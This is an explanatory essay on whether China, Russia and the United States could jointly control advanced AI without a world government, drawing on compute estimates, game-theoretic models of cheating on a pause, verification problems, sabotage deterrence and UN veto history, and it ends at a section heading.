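# Whether China, Russia and the United States could jointly control advanced AI without a world government

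## What joint control would mean and who would have to agree

Joint control of advanced AI means that two or more states share decisions about which systems anyone may build or use. Advanced AI means systems at or beyond the current frontier, including future ones that could outperform people at most or all intellectual work. China, Russia and the United States each guard the right to make these decisions alone, and no higher authority can force them to share it. Whether they could still agree on joint control, and whether the agreement would last, depends on what they would share and who has something to share.

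A government might want joint control because it fears that a rival will gain a big enough lead to dictate terms to everyone else. It might also fear that nobody, including the builders, can control the systems. These fears lead to different bargains. A government that fears only its rival's lead wants to limit the rival, and it loses interest in limits as soon as it expects to win. If it fears the technology itself, it has a reason to accept limits even while it is ahead, provided the others stop too.

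*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on how well founded these fears are. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as a person. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that the harm from doing so grows as systems become more powerful. James Fearon doubts that AI would give any state a decisive lead. Fearon thinks no AI would let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike, because the attack would be immensely complex and impossible to rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movement and equipment cut off from any network. Fearon worries more that AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach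 of individuals and small groups, a danger that all three governments share. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike may still attack first.

Sarah Kreps gives a reason not to slow down at all. She thinks the dangerous time is the long period when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, a limit that only prolongs this uncertainty could do harm. Any limit would have to include some way for each side to see what the other is doing.

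### Four forms of joint control

The mildest form of joint control is a set of common limits on national programmes. Two governments might each promise that no company on their territory will train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations engineers count to measure computing power, or compute. Each government would police its own companies and give up little beyond the choice of how large a system to build. A limit on what systems can do would be more direct than a limit on compute, but developers often discover what a system can do only after training it, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

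Common supervision adds outside inspectors. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites. The agency would share research and benefits among its members and monitor whether they keep to agreed safeguards, eventually with trial inspections of data centers. Auditors would not necessarily see the work itself. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. A state under this kind of supervision gives up the right to keep inspectors out. If large training runs also need approval in advance, it can no longer decide alone when to start one.

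Belfield would encourage states to join by barring those without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. That would put strong pressure on countries that import chips, but it would do little to bring in the United States, whose companies design and buy most of the advanced ones.

In a shared project, states pool money, chips and researchers and build the most advanced systems together. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining national and private projects later, and reach agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. A project among China, Russia and the United States would need such agreements near the start. Members would give up sole control over what to build and who may use it and, if the shared project replaces the national ones, the right to a frontier programme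 of their own.

A shared power to halt lets each party stop the work. Suppose the chips in a large data center need a new electronic license every month, signed by both Washington and Beijing. Either government could shut the data center down by not signing. Each state would give up very little day to day, since it could train what it likes, but it could no longer decide alone whether machines on its own soil keep running. Under a different design, the chips would run until both governments voted to stop them, so either government could keep them running by refusing.

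The forms can be combined, and some depend on others. Without supervision, each government has to trust the others to observe a limit. The power to halt an activity is of little use to a government that cannot detect it.

### Between sovereignty and world government

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over its own territory and policy, including its right to refuse or leave an agreement. A world government would have final legal authority over all states and enough force of its own to make them obey. Much of international politics falls between the two, so it helps to ask of any proposal who has final authority, whether a member can leave, and who controls the force to make members obey.

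| Arrangement | Who has the last word? | Can a member leave? | Who holds the force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty with an exit clause, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Each member | Yes, on three months' notice | The members |
| A body that binds its members by majority, such as the European Union in many areas of law | The majority, within the powers that members have handed over | Yes, as the United Kingdom did in 2020 | The members |
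| The United Nations Security Council | Nine of its fifteen members, if no permanent member objects | The UN Charter has no exit clause | The members, who lend troops |
| A world government | The government itself | No | The government itself |

The United Nations Security Council acts somewhat like a government for 188 of the UN's 193 members. It can order sanctions or authorise war, and its orders bind every member. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its substantive decisions, so it cannot give any of those five an order that the state itself rejects. China, Russia and the United States, the three powers that would have to control advanced AI, could therefore each block a Council order to do so.

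None of the four forms of joint control requires the joint body to have its own army. Even under the monthly licence, states would keep their own soldiers and police, so the arrangement would fall short of world government. Theorists of cooperation disagree about whether an agreement can hold on those terms.

With AI, part of a state's sovereignty depends on where the machines are and who can make them run, so a treaty's text alone can't show whether a state is free to leave. A state may have the legal right to withdraw but lose the AI it wanted to keep, because its chips stop working on the day it goes. A treaty might also forbid withdrawal altogether, but the ban would mean little if the data center were an hour's drive from the state's own troops and its engineers could remove the lock on the chips.

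### What the United States and China hold

The United States has far more AI compute than China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The reliability of any American commitment would therefore depend on the government's ability to make a handful of companies comply.

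In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a data center that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It is probably among the largest in the country. Its working chips have as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the American chip that analysts use as a common unit, though the estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

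Chinese production will not close that gap soon. Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two shortfalls to get roughly 25 times less total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Smuggling has made up part of the difference. Epoch's middle estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, which is about eight times the compute at Horinger and roughly a third of all the compute China had.

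The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by 8 points on its capability index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures cover only released models, so the American lead is longer if American companies keep stronger systems in house.

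The United States has a large lead over China in compute but a small one in models, which makes it awkward to negotiate what to freeze. Freezing compute at present levels would lock in an American advantage of about seven to one, while freezing what models can do would lock in something close to parity and leave the United States with little benefit from the hardware it has bought. The United States also can't easily stop alone, because Chinese developers might catch up within months.

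### Russia's weight

Russia is far behind the United States and China. Epoch attributes 18% of compute to all other countries combined, and Russia's share appears to be small. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) describes a trade that has continued despite sanctions. Some of those chips turned up in drones and cruise missiles. At about $30,000 each, $108 million would buy some 3,600 H100s, less than a twentieth of Horinger's total. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, now intends to run its GigaChat model on Chinese-made chips, according to Trivium China's *Russia wants Chinese GPUs* (2026).

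Most estimates of how far Russian models trail come from the people who build them. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, put the gap with Chinese models at about half a year, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at the same bank, gave the same figure and put the gap with the best American models at perhaps twelve months. He called the lag "not fatal" and blamed poor access to advanced chips, according to Feshchuk's report for Russian state media, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Sberbank has a strong interest in making the gap look small. Speakers at a Russian security conference in September were more pessimistic and expected the lack of compute to widen it, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*.

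Russian customers' choices also support the gloomier view. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that on the business platform of Yandex, the country's main search company, Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text processed in the first half of the year, while the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek together handled nearly 35%. Talent and capital have also left Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of Nebius, which Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands and which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. No firm inside Russia could have won that contract, because of sanctions and because foreign clients fear that Russian state agencies would access their data. In a November speech covered by Vesti.ru's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* (2026), President Putin named electricity and complex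 components as the bottlenecks of the technology race.

The main reason to include Russia is its nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States hold the great majority of the world's warheads, and if Fearon is right that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence, nobody can force Russia into an agreement militarily, however far ahead the others get in AI. Russia can also use its permanent seat on the Security Council to block any attempt to make AI limits binding through that body.

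CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia as not competing at the frontier and concentrating instead on autonomous drones, built largely around American processors and memory. If Russia stayed outside the agreement, it could still disrupt it by sabotaging other countries' data centers or by hosting companies and chips moved there to escape the limits. The danger of Russia becoming such a haven is slight today but would grow with every year that China and the United States held back.

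An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all advanced AI at first, but it would last only if Russia joined. An agreement between only China and Russia would not cover most of the world's compute.

### Why chips and data centers make AI easier to govern

Advanced AI is easier to control than most software, which is close to ungovernable because anyone can copy it for free and a capable programmer can write it on a laptop. Training advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, power and cooling on an industrial scale. Cottier and Bye worked out the capacity of the Horinger campus from commercial satellite images by counting the cooling units on and around its buildings. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, and treated blurred fan blades elsewhere as a sign that the machines were running.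 The chips also come from very few places. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Even a small number of companies can involve many governments, because a firm's headquarters and its work can be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and separates the two locations. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities happens in Switzerland. Having either the headquarters or the work in its country does not by itself give a government control, so the three powers would also need help from countries such as Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, and the Netherlands, where the machines that print them are built.

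Hardware controls can do only so much to support an agreement. A satellite can show that a data center is running but not what it computes. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe regard this as the main obstacle to AI arms control, because military and civilian uses often look identical and inspectors would have to examine economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Smugglers also evade chip controls, and Epoch estimates that they have brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips into China. Belfield concedes that the whole approach would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centers unnecessary. China has about a seventh of America's compute, yet its models are only a few months behind, which suggests that hardware is already a looser constraint than the compute totals imply. Chip controls also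 work best on systems that nobody has trained yet, because anyone can copy a model's weights once its developer has published them.

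## Whether rivals can keep an agreement with no government above them

Hardware makes advanced AI easier to watch, but it doesn't give a state a reason to keep its promises. China, Russia and the United States could sign an agreement tomorrow and break it the day after, because no court or police force stands above them. Some people conclude that only a world government could control so dangerous a technology. The argument has three premises:

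1. Each state gains by cheating, whatever the others do.
2. A promise doesn't bind a state unless someone can punish it for breaking its word.
3. Only a world government could punish a great power.

### Where the argument comes from

Thomas Hobbes supplied the second premise in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people with no ruler have good reason to strike first, and that they can't rely on their agreements until they all submit to a sovereign who can enforce them. Kings have no ruler either, and Hobbes compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. But he never told kings to submit to a ruler of their own. He thought their subjects could still work in safety, so the lack of a ruler did much less harm among states than among individuals. Anyone who uses Hobbes to argue for a world government has to explain why AI would change that.

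In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, and asks what would happen if one ball were a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks humanity would stay exposed to this danger until it had much stronger means of policing individuals and of settling problems among states. In an earlier essay he called the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world government, a global dictatorship, or a set of rules with effective means of enforcing themselves. An AI treaty that reliably held could therefore provide some of the protection Bostrom thinks is needed, and his argument supports a world government only if no such treaty is possible.

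Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, predicts a world state rather than recommending one. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) argues that increasingly destructive weapons and peoples' struggle to be recognised as equals will eventually push states to pool their armed force. Wendt guesses that this will take one or two centuries, which is far too late to help with AI even if he is right.

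### Replies to the three premises

Whether rivals can keep an agreement with no government above them depends on the kind of rivalry. Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978) examines how one state's efforts to make itself safe can leave its neighbours less safe. Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated, when a cheat gains little, and when mutual hostility would badly hurt both sides. It also helps if defence is easier than attack and can be told apart from it. That last condition is hard to meet with AI, since the same data center can serve a hospital or an army. The condition about hostility is easier to meet if an AI race could end in disaster for everyone. How much a state would lose by being cheated depends on whether AI can give anyone a decisive lead, which experts dispute.

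The second premise overlooks that states deal with each other repeatedly. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) uses a repeated game to study when selfish players would cooperate without a central authority. A player who cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, and that threat can deter cheating even when no one polices the agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of spy satellites, where each side leaves the other's alone because it wants to keep its own. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) explains success or failure largely by how far the players' interests overlap, how much they care about the future and how many of them there are. An AI agreement would at least have the advantage of involving only two or three powers.

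The third premise also casts doubt on whether a world government could be created. Unless one state conquered the rest, the great powers would have to create it by agreement, and nothing would force them to keep that agreement until the government's army was stronger than theirs. If they can't keep a narrow promise about AI, it is hard to see how they would keep a promise to disarm. A supporter could answer that they would have to trust each other only during the handover, whereas an AI agreement would require them to comply for decades. But the handover would be the most dangerous moment, because a state that disarmed first could lose everything.

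### A worked example

A simple game shows when the threat of losing future cooperation is enough to keep rivals to an agreement. In each round, two states choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the one that races gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, a pattern known as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

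Now suppose the game repeats without end. Each state values a benefit next period at d times the same benefit now, so if d = 0.9, next period's benefit is worth 90% as much. Each state holds back as long as it believes the other does. If one cheats, the other finds out after L periods, and both race forever after.

A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, for a total value of 3/(1 − d). A cheat gets 5 for L periods and then 1 forever, for a total of [5(1 − d^L) + d^L]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

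3 ≥ 5(1 − d^L) + d^L = 5 − 4d^L, which means **d^L ≥ 0.5**.

The term d^L is the weight a government tempted to cheat gives to benefits at the time the other side responds. It will hold back if it values a benefit then at least half as much as the same benefit today. If periods are years and d is 0.9, the agreement survives even if cheating goes unanswered for six and a half years. A government that valued next year's benefits only half as much as this year's would hold back only if it expected a response within a year. Fearon derived a more general condition of the same kind.

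That is encouraging, but the example assumes that the victim can always catch up. Suppose that cheating has a probability p of winning a permanent lead, worth 5 in every period. With probability 1 − p, things go as before. Multiplied by (1 − d), the expected value of cheating is now

5p + (1 − p)(5 − 4d^L) = 5 − 4(1 − p)d^L.

This is at most 3 when d^L(1 − p) ≥ 0.5. Since d^L can't exceed 1, no amount of patience is enough once p is above one half. Below that, each increase in p shortens the time the other side has to respond.

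| Chance that cheating wins a permanent lead | Longest delay the agreement survives, if d = 0.9 a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 5.6 years |
| 25% | 3.8 years |
| 40% | 1.7 years |
| 50% | None |

Fearon describes the extreme case in an earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. If the first state with superhuman AI could disarm everyone else, China and the United States would be in the gunslingers' position. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would survive, p is low and the threat of a renewed race could sustain an agreement for a long time.

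States also have less reason to cheat when the technology is dangerous. Suppose that a permanent lead has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves the winner with nothing. After the first L periods, the lead is worth an average of 3 a period, which is no more than restraint is worth. States that are patient enough will then keep the agreement unless cheating is certain to win. A government that fears losing control of its own AI therefore needs much less policing than one that fears only its rival.

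The example also suggests how to choose among agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging each agreement by how much it raises the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that leaves huge data centers running under inspection might score badly, because a state could expel the inspectors and put every chip to work the same day.

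All of this depends on the victim responding. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that Washington would. NIPP (2026) contends that American governments are slow to call out violations, and keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped, because they want to protect the arms control process. The record of real treaties will show how fair that is. If a cheat expects such hesitation, L has to include the time the victim spends ignoring the violation.

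The threat to answer cheating by racing also works less well with three states. If Russia cheated and the other two responded by racing, China and the United States would be punishing each other for something neither had done. They would need a penalty aimed only at Russia, which Russia could block in any joint body where it held a veto.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

Repeated dealings work best when the parties stay about equally strong. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, thought that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon found this incomplete because war is expensive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The lack of a government above them matters when one state will have a reason to break the settlement once it is stronger. The other state then has difficulty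 trusting its promise, which is called the commitment problem.

In an invented example of the problem in Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, so the total value is 10. If they fought a war, each side would lose 2 and the winner would get everything. Each has an even chance of winning today, but from next year the rising state's chance will be 70%. An even split forever would be worth 5 to each state, while a war now would be worth only 3 on average.

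The rising state can't bind itself to the even split. Next year the declining state could expect only 1 from a war, which is 30% of 10 minus the 2 lost by fighting. The rising state could then demand nine tenths of the prize, and the declining state would do no worse by accepting than by fighting. Even if the rising state handed over the whole prize this year, peace would be worth only 1.9 to the declining state. So the declining state attacks now, when it can expect 3, although both states would be better off with the even split.

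Even when neither side misreads the other, a declining state may fight a rival that it knows has no wish to invade, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon sees this logic in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. He sees a related logic in 1939, when Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more.

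A country on the verge of superhuman AI would have the same difficulty. It might sincerely promise to share the benefits and leave other governments alone, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory in this way, and says that a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. In the worked example, patience stops helping at that level of risk.

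The problem is worse when power shifts quickly. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state can adjust to a rival that gains a little each year, but it has less time to bargain with one that might leap ahead in months. Tingley shows that when bargaining strength is about to shift, caring more about the future makes conflict more likely, because the declining side has more to lose. He found the same pattern in laboratory bargaining games.

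The obvious remedy is to prevent the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, as European powers once did when they let rivals take compensating territory. A shared AI project could do the same by giving every member the same systems at the same time. Visibility can also help. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that a fully observable military build-up never causes preventive war, because rivals deter it in advance. New data centers are fairly easy to see, but a better training algorithm is not, and it could shift power without any new construction.

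### Agreeing on the terms

Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and Fearon shows that caring about the future makes choosing harder. In his model, two states first hold out for the version that each prefers, and they begin to cooperate only after one gives in. If the deal will last, getting the better version matters much more than avoiding another month of waiting, so both sides hold out longer. If neither gives in at once, halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay.

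With AI, the delay would be dangerous because the race would continue while Washington and Beijing argued over whether to freeze compute or capabilities. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between states of equal bargaining power, since the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them. A deal that rewarded America's full advantage in compute might therefore be the first to collapse, even though it might be the easiest to sell in Washington.

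In his model, states also have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody can enforce. The treaties that exist therefore come mostly from areas where enforcement looked possible, and they probably make cooperation seem easier than it would be in other areas.

Rivals may also care about who gains more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If each state in the worked example likewise subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the minimum d^L rises from 0.5 to about 0.78, and the longest delay that the agreement survives falls from 6.6 years to 2.4. If each subtracts the other's full payoff, mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing, and no agreement can hold.

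An agreement is harder to keep when each state cares about how much it gains compared with its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that such rivalry drives both sides to the lowest tolerable level of safety. But this concern rules out an agreement only in the extreme case where a state cares about nothing else. Such a state would have no reason to prefer a world where both countries thrive to one where both perish, and no government thinks quite like that.

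### Inspections that reveal too much

States seldom let inspectors in, though they should want to if quick detection keeps them honest. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base. When the inspections needed to catch cheating would also expose too much, no agreement satisfies both sides, even if neither intends to cheat.

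Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it no longer had much to hide, because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in nearly every Cold War negotiation. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

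AI looks like a hard case because, as Vaynman and Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, inspectors would have to see too many secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns little about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel. Instead of limiting AI itself, the cartel would enforce standards that keep military systems distinct from civilian ones, for example by requiring special hardware. That might calm an arms race, but it would do nothing about a civilian system that its builders couldn't control.

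The most successful arms limits of the interwar years covered large warships, which foreign spies could count without an inspector coming aboard. A cap on very large data centers might work similarly. Researchers are also trying to build checks that show whether a country is complying without revealing anything else, and the prospects for an agreement depend heavily on whether they succeed.

Domestic politics may also matter. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible. Rivals might therefore reject good terms for years and then suddenly accept them.

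### Sabotage in place of an enforcer

A state could respond to a rival's cheating by sabotaging the rival's AI project instead of racing to match it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so each great power would disable any rival project that seemed close to dominance. Because every state would expect this response, they argue, none would try to achieve dominance.

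*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such a conflict could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip factories. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of those countries could retaliate with a nuclear arsenal comparable to that of Russia, China or the United States.

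If sabotage worked, it would do some of what a world government is supposed to do. A country that cheated would be less likely to gain a permanent lead, so p in the worked example would be lower. Russia could also enforce limits without having advanced AI of its own, because damaging a data center takes far fewer resources than equipping one.

But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and reliably stop it. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt both. Progress toward the most powerful systems will be hard for outsiders to judge. America's AI industry is so large and varied that an attacker would struggle to cripple it. A missile strike would do more damage than a hidden cyberattack, but nobody could launch one anonymously, and it could start a war.

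Mueller also writes that a government that announces exactly what will trigger retaliation invites a rival to go right up to that limit, while a vague announcement may lead the rival to misjudge the limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer cooperation and deterrence to racing, but warn that new technology could make deterrence temporary. For instance, if a developer learned to train powerful systems on scattered chips, its rivals would have no obvious target.

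The threat of sabotage also makes inspections harder. Inspectors need an accurate list of a country's data centers, but a rival could use the same list to choose targets. The more governments rely on sabotage to enforce an agreement, the more reason each has to hide the facilities that the agreement requires it to reveal. Sabotage may therefore work better as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one.

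### What models of an AI race add

Several researchers have built games about AI development. In an early one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams neglect safety to finish first. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the danger in this game grows when teams know too much about each other's progress. Those teams had no agreement to protect, so the result need not count against inspections. A developer that knows a rival is just ahead can be tempted to cut corners, but inspections showing that the rival has stopped can make it safe for the developer to stop too.

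Roussel and colleagues model two states choosing whether to pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be. If the states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the state behind takes the opportunity to race.

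This undermines the first premise of the argument for a world government. Cheating isn't always in a state's interest, and two states that were frightened enough would need no enforcer. Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving in that direction, and cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The letters and the poll show what researchers and the public think, but are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Washington believe.

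*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies what happens after two states agree to pause. In its main example, one state is six months behind the other. If it secretly continued while the leader paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader and slows as it gets closer. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the secret project and restart.

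During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their systems stays the same, but the later a secret project starts, the faster it would close that gap. A project begun one year into the pause would take 8.6 months, and one begun after two years would take 5.7 months. The countries therefore need more and more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to them.

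| Change to Gan's main example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

The last row bears on when to negotiate. China is currently closer to the follower in Gan's main example than to an equal, but if its chip production grows, an agreement will become harder to keep. Roussel and colleagues also find that near equals are the most likely to race. Both models therefore give the United States a reason to negotiate while it is still ahead, even though it will feel the least need to do so then.

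At the minimum level needed to deter cheating, Gan's monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A country that wanted to be safe, and not merely to make cheating unattractive, would have to pay for more monitoring.

Great fear of AI can also weaken the threat that holds the agreement together, which is that the leader will race if the follower cheats. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, so a leader who discovered cheating would rather stay paused and fall behind than join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after about six months of safety research, and rising monitoring costs then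 end the agreement after 10.4 months. A narrower punishment, such as cutting off a cheater's supply of chips, might be easier to believe.

Gan's dates aren't forecasts. Gan chose the values that the two governments place on survival and control, and says that no evidence guides them. The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. It also leaves out a third power. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the two governments would still have to settle on cooperation. The direction of the results is more useful than the numbers. In the model, a pause gets harder to maintain as chips accumulate, so a limit on new chips would help preserve a limit on new systems.

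### What role-play can and can't show

Role-playing exercises include some of the anger, confusion and bad luck that equations leave out. The best known is Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018. Participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. Its designers wanted to explore possible futures and make people aware of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

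*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. An expert in drawing out judgements questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen. Players often reached international agreements but then often had trouble keeping them. This fits the theory fairly well, since it suggests that signing an agreement is easier than making it last. Races were also destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

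These games are weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail. The findings are the impressions of three people who ran the games, not a count of outcomes under controlled conditions. The facilitators also decided how dangerous the technology was and whether cheating worked, so a game in which racing ends badly partly reflects their views. An exercise meant to teach players about catastrophe may also make them more cautious than a cabinet would be.

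Volunteers also lack much of what influences a government's decisions. They have no voters, generals or companies to satisfy, and they can't lose office for trusting the wrong rival. They have no decades of grievance or secret intelligence to draw on. The game ends after some hours, so players have little of the long future that sustains cooperation in theory. Laboratory experiments such as Tingley's allow cleaner comparisons, but the players risk small sums of money rather than their country's independence.

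Role-play is better at exposing gaps in a plan than at predicting what leaders would do. If players repeatedly find that nobody has the authority to declare a violation, or that a company can evade a promise its government made, negotiators can fix the problem before they sign. But they can't learn from 43 games whether Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin or an American president would hold back after finding out that a rival had cheated.

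## What a veto does to a joint body

An AI agreement has to specify who may declare a violation and how the members vote on it. Great powers usually refuse to join a security body unless each of them has a veto, which lets one member block a decision that the others support. A veto assures a state that the others can't turn the body against it after it joins. But a member can also use its veto to stop the body from doing its job, or demand something in return for letting the body act.

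The leaders of the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union all wanted a veto in the UN Security Council, according to James (2023) in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, although popular accounts blame Stalin for it. They disagreed about whether a country could use its veto in its own disputes. The Soviet Union insisted that it could. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and the Soviets expected no support on the Council. The Americans and the British expected plenty of support, so they could more easily promise to abstain. Even so, Roosevelt worried in January 1945 that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. The journalist James Reston wrote that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed a weaker veto, and that "no group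 of nations can withstand such a coalition".

According to Bosco's *Five to Rule Them All*, the Council is also meant to prevent conflict among the great powers. A veto helps because it stops a majority from committing the members to a war against one of the strongest. China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and each would want the same assurance from an AI body.

### What a veto costs

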